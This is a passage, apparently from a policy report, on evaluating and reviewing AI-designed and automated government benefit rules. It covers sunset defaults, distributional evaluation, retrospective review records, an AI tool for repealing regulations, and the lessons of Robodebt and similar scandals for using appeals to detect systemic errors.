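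Legislators also have to be willing to let the default take effect. Nobody would believe a threat to stop all pensions, so a pension formula with that default would face no real test at renewal. Reverting to the previous formula is more believable, but the government has to keep that formula up to date. If prices have risen 30% since it was last in force, a benefit that returns to its old level of €500 will buy only what about €385 did then.

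A default that legislators can tolerate may still be harsh for claimants. In 2021 the United States temporarily increased its child tax credit and paid part of it monthly. Congress did not extend the increase, and the smaller credit returned in 2022. Child poverty rose from 5.2% to 12.4% under the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts taxes and benefits. The credit explains only part of that rise, because other pandemic payments had also ended. Families had no vote on the deadline and little time to adjust. A legislature could require a decision at least six months before any benefit changes.

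Each time an AI-designed rule comes up for renewal, the legislature could have a planner produce a rival schedule, so that members compare two options instead of only deciding whether to continue one. The rival should come from a different simulation so that the two schedules do not share mistaken assumptions.

Renewal can also depend on evidence. Underhill and Ayres describe one version in which the legislature must still vote after a favourable evaluation, and another in which the law continues automatically. Automatic continuation avoids bargaining and accidental lapses, but it leaves the decision to the evaluator. In their experiment the evaluator was the health department, which in practice might be judging its own programme. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes having inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, periodically review major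 regulations, starting with a pilot.

Even good evaluators can miss real effects. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect, a clause that ends every rule without proven benefits would end one in five of the rules that work. The clause could allow one short extension when the result is inconclusive. It should not allow a second, because an agency could otherwise keep its rule by running studies too small to find anything.

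## Ex post evaluation and who gained or lost

Ex post evaluation means measuring a rule's actual effects once it is in force. Without it, legislators deciding whether to renew the rule have little evidence except the forecasts that persuaded them to adopt it.

Those forecasts are a poor substitute because they usually depend on the same assumptions as the rule. The UK triple lock is on course to cost about three times its original estimate, largely because earnings and prices have been more volatile than forecasters expected. An AI-designed rule and its forecast can share all their assumptions, because the same simulation may produce both.

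### How accurate forecasts have been

In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost forecasts for 28 regulations with later studies of the actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 regulations and too low for only three. Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate for rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, and were too high about as often as they were too low.

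Total costs were lower than forecast mainly because the rules had changed behaviour less than expected. If a ministry expects 100 factories to install a filter for €2 million each and only 60 do, the cost is €120 million instead of €200 million, but the rule also removes about 40% less pollution. A benefit that costs less than forecast may also have failed to reach the people it was meant for.

The US Office of Management and Budget checked 47 federal rules in 2005. Agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 of them and underestimated it for 14. The sample was not random, because researchers can check only the rules for which somebody collected data. *Regulatory Policy*, a study of retrospective analysis in the United States, found that many of these analyses estimated only costs or only benefits, so they could not establish whether a rule had been worthwhile. It also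 found that the road safety regulator reviewed its rules regularly, while the Environmental Protection Agency rarely did.

### What to prepare before the rule starts

Suppose a new housing benefit formula starts in January. To find out whether it pushes tenants into arrears, the agency has to record in December how many are already behind with their rent. It also has to choose a comparison group, the outcomes it will report and the groups it will report them for, and, as in a pilot, it should do this before it sees any results. It should also save its forecast for each group and the assumptions behind it, so that evaluators can tell which assumption failed if the forecast is wrong.

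Payment records are incomplete for evaluating who gained or lost, just as they are for repaying claimants. If the new formula removes 5,000 of 100,000 claimants and pays the rest €10 more a month, the next month's records will show only gains, because the 5,000 who lost their payments will no longer be in them. An evaluator therefore has to follow everyone who was on the register before the change, as well as new applicants whom the agency refuses.

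Few governments prepare for ex post evaluation when they write rules. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* (2015) examined 22 high-priority rules that US agencies had proposed and found that none included a plan for review and only 36% included quantitative measures of success. The American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022) reports that agencies often fail to disclose all the assumptions behind their forecasts, which prevents outsiders from evaluating the rules themselves.

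According to the *Regulatory Policy Outlook* (OECD, 2025), fewer than half of the OECD's 38 member countries, most of them rich, require officials to set out how they will measure progress towards a rule's immediate goals. About a quarter require indicators for long-term goals. Poland, one of the exceptions, asks officials to name a date and measures for evaluation in its template for new rules.

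### What an average hides

Now suppose the new formula gives 90% of claimants €20 a month more and the other 10% €100 a month less. The average change is

$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 100 = 8$$

One claimant in ten loses €1,200 a year, even though an official could truthfully announce that nine in ten are better off and that the average claimant gains €8 a month.

A distributional table reports results separately for different groups. Here is one for 100,000 claimants, in a case where the formula has started to count disability allowances as income:

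| Group | Claimants | Share who lose | Average change per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poorer half | 50,000 | 10% | +€8 |
| Richer half | 50,000 | 10% | +€8 |
| Urban | 80,000 | 7.5% | +€11 |
| Rural | 20,000 | 20% | −€4 |
| Single parents | 10,000 | 30% | −€16 |
| Other households | 90,000 | 7.8% | +€10.67 |
| Disabled | 12,000 | 66.7% | −€60 |
| Not disabled | 88,000 | 2.3% | +€17.27 |

Only the breakdown by disability points to the cause of the problem. A breakdown by income alone would suggest that the formula treats everyone alike, while the regional and household figures suggest a moderate problem in rural areas and a larger one among single parents. Disabled claimants lose €60 on average, but this is misleading because a third of them gain €20 and the rest lose €100. The table needs to show the share who lose as well as the average.

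Finer breakdowns can reveal losers that broad ones miss, such as disabled people in rural areas. Canada's Gender-based Analysis Plus, described in the OECD's *Regulating for people*, combines characteristics such as age, disability, income and location for this reason. The agency can calculate payments to each group exactly from its records. But when it has to estimate an outcome, such as a change in employment, checking more groups produces more false alarms.

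A rule is not necessarily faulty because some people lose money under it. Parliament may have meant to take money from them, for example by raising a top tax rate. An evaluation should therefore compare the actual losers with those in the forecast. If the forecast showed no losses for disabled people, their losses in the table are evidence of a design error.

Someone also has to decide whether the gains justify the losses. Among 100 claimants, the gains total €1,800 and the losses €1,000, so the formula passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it fails if a euro lost counts for more than 1.8 times as much as a euro gained. British guidance allows officials to give more weight to effects on poorer households, as did US guidance from 2023, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025. Critics object that weights are subjective and encourage groups to fight for favourable ones. The OECD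 recommends publishing weighted and unweighted results side by side. Publishing the break-even weight, here 1.8, would be simpler and would leave the judgement to legislators.

Governments have reasons to avoid tables showing who gained or lost from a rule. The OECD notes that officials may lack the data or the time, and that identifying the losers can help those people organise against the rule. Such opposition can hurt ministers politically, but it helps anyone who wants the rule corrected.

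### Finding a comparison

The table above covers changes in payments. To find out whether a rule changed what people do, an evaluator needs an estimate of what would have happened without it.

The most reliable method for a rule that will eventually cover everyone is a randomized rollout. An agency with 60 offices could draw lots to decide which 30 apply the new formula in January and which wait until July. The offices that wait serve as a control group for six months. But six months is too short to observe whether people retrain or move house. Claimants in the waiting offices may also change their behaviour early because they know what is coming, which makes the effect look smaller. An agency cannot use this method if the law requires the same start date everywhere.

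Another approach compares changes across groups. Suppose a new rule covers only parents, and their employment rate rises from 60% to 64%, while the rate for other claimants rises from 70% to 72%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. This assumes that without the rule both rates would have risen by the same amount. An evaluator can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, but cannot rule out that something else, such as a new childcare subsidy, helped only parents.

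If the rule covers everyone, the evaluator can compare people it affected more with people it affected less. Claimants who lost €100 a month might work three days a year more than claimants who lost €50. That difference reflects the effect of losing the extra €50, but not anything that happened to both groups, such as a fall in wages because so many people were looking for work.

Evaluators can also compare people on either side of a threshold. If a benefit stops at a yearly income of €20,000, people who earn €19,900 and €20,100 are alike in most respects, but only the first group receives it. The comparison fails if people can choose their side, for instance by turning down an extra shift. An unusually large number of incomes just below the limit suggests that they are doing so. The result applies only to people near the limit, and the method does not work for a smooth tax schedule without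 cut-offs.

The notch that a 1977 law created in US pensions is unusually useful for evaluation because people cannot change their date of birth. In 2006 Stephen Snyder and William Evans compared people born just before and just after the cut-off at the start of 1917. The younger group, who had smaller pensions, worked more after retirement and had lower death rates. A forecast of the law's cost would not have covered either result, so evaluators need to look beyond the outcomes the designers had in mind.

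### When everyone gets the rule at once

An agency can run current cases through the old code, as in the parallel run before release, and compare each person's payment under the old and new rules. This works even if the new rule started everywhere on the same day, but it measures only the direct effect of the formula, not changes in behaviour.

Rerunning the old formula on current earnings can give a very inaccurate estimate of what a rule change costs. Suppose a benefit of €600 a month used to fall by 60 cents for each euro earned and now falls by 40 cents. Because of the change, a claimant with no earnings takes a part-time job paying €500 a month and now receives €400 in benefit. The old formula would pay €300 on those earnings, so the new rule appears to cost the agency €100 a month. In fact it saves €200, because without the new rule the claimant would still be out of work and receiving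 €600.

A before-and-after comparison includes changes in behaviour, but also everything else that changed in the same period. Costa Rica required producers to add folic acid to staple foods to prevent birth defects. OECD's *Outlook* cites a hospital study that found that among newborns with spina bifida, the share with the most severe lesions fell from 7% to 1%. The biological mechanism is well established, so the policy is probably responsible for much of the fall. A similar change in employment would be much weaker evidence of a policy's effect, because employment depends on the whole economy.

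### How retrospective review works in practice

Governments usually call a later check on a regulation a retrospective review. Many such reviews involve no measurement. Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to consider the continued need for a rule, complaints about it, its complexity, its overlap with other rules, and changes since the last evaluation. An agency can consider all five without estimating any of the rule's effects, and the list does not include who gained or lost.

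The duty applies only to rules with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", a phrase the Act does not define. *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that agencies decided 73% of a sample of rules from 2022 and 2023 did not qualify. According to American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, the Act has no penalty for skipping a review, and no federal court has ever struck down a rule for breaching the Act.

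American Action Forum counts 46 rules that the EPA has reviewed or is reviewing under section 610, compared with 388 completed actions that affected small entities. The 12% ratio is not a compliance rate, because some of the 388 actions are too recent to be due for review and others did not have a significant impact. The record of the US health department (HHS) is harder to excuse. The Mercatus Center reports that in early 2021 HHS could identify only three final actions that had resulted from section 610 reviews since 2011.

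Every US president from Carter to Trump has also told agencies to review existing rules. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), which followed up on President Obama's 2011 order, found that 22 agencies had planned more than 650 reviews and completed 246 of them, with final action, by August 2013. HHS's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* reports that HHS had completed 33 of its 83 reviews and issued 247 rules in the same period.

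More than 90% of the 246 completed reviews led an agency to revise, clarify or eliminate regulatory text, but agencies quantified expected savings in only 38. An earlier report, GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), covered over 1,300 reviews by nine agencies between 2001 and 2006. It found that reviews required by law or presidential order most often changed nothing, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often. The most likely explanation is that agencies volunteer to review rules they already want to change. A high rate of amendment therefore does not prove that the reviews were rigorous.

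The European Commission's "evaluate first" policy is to evaluate a law before proposing to revise it. The Commission judges the law by its effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, consistency with other laws, and advantage over national action. A scrutiny board checks some of the evaluations. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2018 that this system compared well with those of most member states, but that laws were often unclear about what kind of review they required and when.

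The OECD's *Ex post evaluation* scores governments from 0 to 4 on their procedures for evaluating laws. The average for national laws was 1.34 in 2024, up from 0.89 in 2014, and the EU scored at least 2. Seven of the 38 countries require periodic evaluation of all national laws, and 14 have no requirement at all. Just under half of OECD members report an evaluation that led to a tangible improvement. Forecasts of a measure's effects still receive far more attention than later evaluations. In 2024–25 the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises departments' evidence, examined 70 assessments of proposed measures and seven reviews of existing ones.

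Completed reviews probably rarely report results by group, though this is unconfirmed. The most common results in GAO's 2014 report were more effective rules, lower burdens and clearer text. Even before adopting a rule, most governments assess effects on broad categories such as firms and citizens. About 85% of OECD members consult affected people during evaluations, which helps, but consultation favours people who have an organisation to represent them. The 8,000 disabled people who lost out in the example may not know they have anything in common.

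One review that changed a rule concerned American meat labels. Producers could put "Product of USA" on meat from animals raised abroad, provided they processed it in the United States. After petitioners complained that this misled shoppers, the food safety agency ran a consumer survey. Consumers commonly understood the label to mean that the animal had been born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the country, and in 2024 the agency changed the rule to match. The survey was probably effective because it addressed a narrow question. It did not measure whether consumers had overpaid or which farmers had lost sales.

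### AI that reviews existing rules

AI can read regulations much faster than the staff who usually review them. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that in 2025 DOGE planned to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations with an AI tool and eliminate about 100,000 of them by January 2026. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. One employee said it had made several errors. Nobody seems to have published an error rate, and the number of regulations that agencies have repealed because of the tool is unconfirmed.

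Documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* presented eliminating rules as "the default case" for HUD's legal and policy staff. This reverses the agency's usual default, in which a rule survives unless someone makes a case against it.

A repeal target can itself cause errors. If 20% of regulations deserve repeal, a plan to remove half of all regulations has to remove at least 30 good ones for every 100 in force. Even without a target, a model can wrongly flag many useful rules. If 100 of 1,000 rules are obsolete and a model correctly classifies 90% of the obsolete rules and 90% of the useful ones, it will flag 90 obsolete rules and 90 useful ones.

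An agency could measure these errors cheaply by drawing 200 sections at random, having lawyers judge them without seeing the model's answers, and counting wrongly flagged rules and missed ones separately. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* suggests asking a model the same question several times, since disagreement between its answers is a sign of uncertainty. It also notes that a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits all of them. A model's statement that no law requires a rule is similarly hard to verify.

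Newer models should make fewer legal mistakes than those of 2025, but they still cannot learn a rule's effects from its text. A model can spot a reference to a repealed statute or a duplicated form, but the housing formula in the example would contain no such errors, and its harm would appear only in data on the people it covers. AI would be more useful for analysing that data. It could draft breakdowns that nobody had thought to request, or find that 300 complaints in different words describe the same loss. An evaluator would then have to confirm each pattern on separate data, because a model that searches thousands of groups will find some patterns that are due to chance.

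Repeals need evaluation too. The OECD's *Way forward towards efficient and effective regulatory simplification* urges governments to be open about the outcomes of simplification, including whether it brought the expected savings.

### Who should evaluate, and who has to respond

The agency that runs a rule has the best data, but it also has a reputation to protect. It is much more likely to admit that a form is too long than that its main formula has failed. The Mercatus Center considers impartial review by the responsible agency nearly impossible, which is too strong, since agencies do amend their own rules.

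Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, distinguish three goals of retrospective review: checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving the rule, and teaching regulators lessons they can use elsewhere. They attribute the slow progress of such review in the United States partly to institutions that do not suit these goals. An agency is well placed to improve its own rule. It has little reason to spend money on lessons for other agencies, such as whether a certain kind of forecast is always too optimistic, so a central body would have to do that work.

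To evaluate an algorithmic economic rule, the agency could collect the data and rerun the old formula, while an audit office chooses the method, writes the report and publishes it without needing the agency's approval. University researchers could repeat the analysis if they had secure access to the records. If the rule was designed by AI, the evaluator should be independent of both the agency and the team that built the simulator.

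Agencies told GAO in 2007 that time and resources were the most critical barriers to review, and in 2014 they again cited competing demands on staff and a lack of data. *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), from ACUS, the US government's adviser on administrative procedure, recommends that agencies consider which rules need regular review beyond those the law already covers. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) reports that little research has examined how well periodic reviews work. A legislature could require full evaluations only for rules that move large sums, and just the rerun and the distributional table for the rest.

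Publishing a report does not oblige anyone to act on it. The law could require the responsible minister to publish, within six months, a decision to keep, amend or repeal the rule, with reasons, and to defend that decision before a parliamentary committee. This would be a lighter requirement than automatic expiry. Colombia already publishes evaluations together with the government's responses.

The law could add a trigger based on losses instead of averages. For example, the minister might have to propose an amendment or compensation if more than 5% of any listed group lost over €50 a month and the forecast had not shown it. The housing formula would set off this trigger, even though it would pass any test based on its average gain of €8. Legislators should still vote on the amendment, because an unexpected loss shows that something is wrong but not what the new formula should be.

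## Individual appeals and systemic errors

An evaluation may take a year or more to show that a rule is faulty, but people harmed by the rule can appeal within weeks. In an appeal, a senior official, tribunal or court reviews one decision. That is enough if a clerk misread a payslip, but not if the error is systemic, meaning that a fault in the rule itself makes many decisions wrong in the same way.

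Suppose an agency sends 40,000 wrong debt notices. If 2% of the recipients appeal and 75% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 600 notices and the other 39,400 stand. A tribunal that overturns three-quarters of the notices it reviews has good reason to suspect the formula that produced them, but the agency can truthfully report that 98.5% of its notices were not overturned.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

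Australians who work while on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on the amount. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, checked these reports against figures that employers had given the tax office, often covering a whole year. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the average as the person's earnings in each one. Kyrou, a judge, now heads the federal tribunal that hears benefit appeals.

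Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $150. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the full amount. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. She owes nothing. But the software averages her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit to $125. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525, and a 10% recovery fee brings the bill to about $6,078.

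Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. Someone on the same benefit all year who earned $300 one fortnight and $700 the next would lose the same total amount whether the reduction was based on actual or averaged income. A test on people with fairly steady work could therefore have missed the fault, which mainly hurt students, casual workers and others who worked for only part of the year.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers picked out the largest discrepancies, reviewed those files by hand and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the department's figure, for periods going back to 2010–11. If they did not reply, or their explanation did not satisfy the department, the department assumed that it had overpaid them and that they were at fault. It then took the money from their benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

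The department's lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The government went ahead without changing the law.

### Hundreds of rulings and no correction

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Carney had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. It found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but continued to average other people's income.

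The Canberra Times reports that Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year and learned in September that the tribunal appointment would not continue after almost 40 years. A royal commission later found too little evidence to conclude that ending the appointment was an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so the department lost on this point in 79% of cases. A minister told parliament there were 424 adverse decisions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and the small difference from Kyrou's figure is unexplained. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts around 210 rulings that the scheme was unlawful. These are probably a subset of Kyrou's 431, which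 include every decision that found the department's figures unreliable because of averaging, only some of which ruled on its legality.

The department did not appeal any of these losses. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 one internal recommendation was against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also justified continuing on the grounds that tribunal members disagreed about averaging. This was a weak excuse because, as the royal commission found, the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the law that might make it unlawful. Nobody told the head of the department about the adverse rulings, although social security law required that official to take account of them.

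In 2018 Carney criticised the scheme in a law journal. In response to that article and another tribunal ruling, officials sought advice from an outside law firm, whose draft in August concluded that averaging was not permitted. The department never had the draft completed and did not act on it.

The scheme ended only after a court case. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. Legal aid lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

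By then the scheme had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or cancel $1.751 billion. The 2020 settlement added $112 million in compensation. Claimants later argued that this was too little, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million, which would average about $900 per person affected. Carney puts the total cost of repayments, cancelled debts and settlements at $2.4 billion.

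### Michigan and the Netherlands

Two other scandals show what difference the courts can make.

| | Robodebt | Michigan unemployment fraud | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 526,000 | About 35,000 wrong fraud findings | More than 40,000 parents recognised so far |
| Known error rate | All debts based on averaging lacked a legal basis | 93% of fully automated findings, 44% of those with some human involvement | No overall figure |
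| Faulty practice | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | 2005–2019 |
| Part the courts played | A test case ended it | Lawsuits helped to end it and later won damages | The highest court upheld it until October 2019 |

In October 2013 Michigan introduced software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It sometimes spread the quarterly wages an employer reported evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made two years later. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 plus interest. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

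Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the state stopped fully automated findings that autumn. It then reviewed about 22,000 of those findings and 31,000 others. It finished the review in August 2017 and refunded about $21 million. A class action for damages that began in 2015 reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice before the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

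In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality as one indicator helped choose which families to investigate, but the harshest part of the system was an all-or-nothing repayment rule. If childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents had proof of paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the tax authority would reclaim the full €10,000.

Some lower-court judges thought this disproportionate, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled that the law required it, so parents who appealed usually lost. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the issue. The Council of State changed its interpretation of the law in October 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Years later, officials were still processing compensation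 claims.

A tribunal that tracked successful appeals would have caught Robodebt but missed the Dutch rule, because successful appeals reveal only departures from the law. If a legislature enacts an AI-designed benefit formula that wrongly penalises disabled people, each of them will receive what the law prescribes and lose on appeal. Carney considers a future scheme that is lawful but has all of Robodebt's other faults, and doubts that the safeguards of the time would have stopped it without a change of government. To expose such faults, tribunals would also have to report cases in which a claimant lost but the result was plainly not what the rule was meant to produce.

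### Why individual wins do not add up

Very few people appeal. Carney estimates that one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached the tribunal, and Kyrou's figure of 545 decisions implies about one in 1,460. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the department had added without a legislative basis. The department also delayed or refused to issue the formal decision that a person needed in order to appeal.

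People who appeal are not typical, so the share who win is a poor estimate of the share of decisions that are wrong. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 notices are wrong, and 3% of people with a wrong notice appeal but only 1% of the rest do. The tribunal will see 1,200 wrong notices and 600 right ones, so 67% of the notices it sees will be wrong, compared with 40% of all notices. In the last quarter of 2025, 58% of British social security appeals that reached a hearing ended in the claimant's favour, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025*, but the share of all British benefit decisions that are wrong may be quite different. Appeal results can also understate the error rate, if the people with the strongest cases are too ill or too frightened to appeal.

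An agency can make its record look better by settling the appeals it is most likely to lose. Suppose claimants would win 70 of 100 appeals. If the agency concedes the 50 strongest, the tribunal decides the other 50 and finds for the claimant in 20. The published reversal rate falls from 70% to 40%, although the rule has not changed.

Even a clear ruling may apply to only one person. Tribunal decisions, unlike those of higher courts, do not normally bind anyone in later cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence* describes how US agencies sometimes decline to apply a court's reading of the law to other people, in some cases even when the same court will hear the next appeal. An agency may have a fair reason to wait if courts disagree, but a claimant without a lawyer then has to win the same argument again.

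Individual appeals can reveal a systemic error only if somebody notices the pattern across cases. The tribunal did not label Robodebt cases, so to identify them royal commission staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They could not do this for internal reviews, and nobody knows how many people gave up at that stage.

### Australia's new tribunal

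Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024. Its president must inform ministers and agencies of systemic issues in its cases. A panel of senior members can decide important questions, and other members, except judges, must have regard to its decisions. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing and must publish decisions with significant legal or policy consequences. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which had lost its funding in 2015. The council is an expert body that can investigate systemic faults.

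Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. This is plausible, because the department would have had to attend any hearing before the senior panel, and the panel's decision would have been public. But an agency could still concede a case before the panel ruled, as happened with Masterton.

The senior panel started slowly. A year after the tribunal opened, Kyrou (2025) reported in *The Administrative Review Tribunal* that the panel had several hearings due in the coming months, on disability support, asylum and migration. None of those listed concerned social security. It is unconfirmed how many guidance decisions have followed, or whether the power to compel attendance has been used. By September 2025 the tribunal had about 120,000 unfinished cases, nearly twice as many as its predecessor had two years earlier, but only 1,598 of them concerned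 social security.

The tribunal had completed 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by July. This rate of about 2% may be adequate, since most cases raise no new point of law. But second-tier social security hearings, which used to be public, are now private, so outsiders have to trust the tribunal to publish the right decisions.

According to *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026), the duty to report systemic issues had produced two notices by July 2026. Kyrou issued the second in September 2025, after a member of the registry staff noticed the same hardship recurring in different files. The tax office was automatically taking people's refunds to repay family benefit debts, even if they had already agreed on a repayment plan. Both agencies involved denied that this was a decision anyone could appeal.

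The Administrative Review Council decided in November 2025 to investigate how the Commissioner of Taxation recovers family assistance debts. It planned to report between July and September 2026, according to its *Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry*, and was still drafting recommendations in late July. The council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) also notes a new bill that addresses part of the problem, but the bill's outcome is unconfirmed.

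This would have been too slow for Robodebt, because an agency has three months after a notice to tell the council what it is doing. Robodebt raised an average of about 3,300 debts a week over its lifetime, so another 43,000 people might have received one in those three months. At the peak of 20,000 a week that Carney cites, the number would have been 260,000.

The new system also missed a serious fault. Since April 2022, software had been cancelling unemployment payments in ways that did not match the law. Carney points out that the tribunal neither detected the fault nor referred it. The responsible department eventually paused the cancellations itself.

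### When the tribunal may be wrong

Kyrou's first notice, in December 2024, shows why an agency should not always rewrite its rule after losing one case. It arose from income apportionment, in which officials divided pay by days when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. If someone earned $1,400 over 14 days, ten of them in the first fortnight, officials counted $1,000 in the first fortnight and $400 in the second. This was much fairer than Robodebt's averaging, but before December 2020 the law did not allow officials to spread earnings across fortnights this way.

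Questions in the Senate and several tribunal decisions exposed the problem in 2020 and early 2021. The benefits agency stopped raising the affected debts in mid-2021 but did not pause recovery until October 2023, after the ombudsman had called the practice unlawful. About 5.5 million old debts may be affected, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee. Officials can confirm this only by reading each file, which would take 3,000 people about a year at one hour per file.

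In 2024 a panel of the old tribunal that included Kyrou ruled on how to calculate these debts. The department disagreed, appealed and paused the affected cases, but it kept applying its own reading to people who asked for a decision. Kyrou asked in the notice whether an agency may do that. The council declined to hold an inquiry, but in June 2026 it published guidance, which the Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) summarises. An agency that disagrees with a ruling can appeal, ask for a temporary stay or pause similar cases. Otherwise it has to apply the ruling to everyone.

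By then the Federal Court had ruled for the department, and the High Court later upheld the department's reading of the law. The courts approved its method for recalculating old debts, but the department accepted that its earlier practice had often been unlawful. Parliament then retroactively validated that practice, expanded debt waivers and set up a scheme to resolve affected cases. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) confirms that the change became law.

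Retroactive validation spares an agency millions of recalculations, but it can also take away a claim that someone would have won. Validation was easier to defend here because the errors went in both directions. In a sample, 35% to 40% of people would have owed slightly more without apportionment. Appeals would not have revealed this, because people don't appeal against debts that are too small.

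Britain had almost the opposite problem with averaging. In 2024–25, carers who earned more than £151 in a week lost that week's entire Carer's Allowance of £81.90. Someone who alternated between £100 and £180 earned £140 on average, but without averaging would lose the allowance every second week, or about £2,130 a year. In November 2025, an independent review by Liz Sayce found that official guidance on when to average earnings had not matched the law since 2015. The government agreed to reassess about 200,000 cases and expected roughly 26,000 people to owe less or nothing. Newspaper investigations and carers' organisations had done more than appeals to expose the problem.

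### Dealing with many cases at once

A class action avoids the problem of low appeal rates because it can cover people who never complained. Australian class actions normally include every member of the affected group who does not opt out. The Robodebt settlements therefore reached hundreds of thousands of people, compared with a few hundred who won at the tribunal. But class actions are slow, and they mostly repay losses rather than prevent them. A test case can stop a rule sooner, but it needs a claimant who will refuse a settlement and funding for a lawyer. Carney warns that no law prevents a future government from barring legal aid bodies from such cases.

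Ombudsmen can investigate a rule without waiting for an appeal. In October 2026 Australia's ombudsman criticised a tool that assesses older people for care, because assessors could not change its result even when they thought it clinically wrong. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

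Such investigations depend on the ombudsman's independence. During Robodebt, the ombudsman had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports. A 2025 law gives the office better access to agency records and requires officials to help it, but more documents would not have made the ombudsman more willing to publish the doubts it already had.

### Using appeals as an alarm

Appeals rarely correct a faulty rule, but they often provide the first clear warning of one. Tribunals also give reasons for their decisions, which payment data cannot provide. Carney's 2017 ruling identified the legal fault in Robodebt, and tribunal decisions helped expose income apportionment.

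A legislature could act on such warnings by requiring that a rule be suspended automatically when reversals pass a threshold. Suppose claimants normally win 30% of appeals. If a rule were no worse than others, they would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of winning 16 of the first 20 appeals against it. Claimants won about 80% of appeals against Robodebt's averaging, which is the same rate. At the average pace of the 545 decisions, the first 20 would have taken roughly three months.

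The tribunal would have to count reversals separately for each rule. If claimants win 79 of 100 appeals against a faulty formula and 30% of 9,900 other appeals, the formula raises the overall reversal rate only from 30% to 30.5%. Cases that the agency concedes should count as reversals. Otherwise, the agency could keep a faulty rule running by settling appeals against it. Reversals at internal review should count too, because most disputes end there. A registrar could record the rule and the ground of each appeal when it arrives, which would take a minute or two.

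The suspension should stop new debt notices and the collection of existing debts, but benefits should continue. If the government mistakenly pauses collection of a valid $2,000 debt for a year, it loses about $80 at 4% interest, whereas a claimant who wrongly loses $2,000 may fall behind on rent. The agency could resume collection if a court later sided with it, as happened with apportionment. If the suspended formula sets the benefit itself, the law would need a fallback, such as the previous formula or last month's payment.

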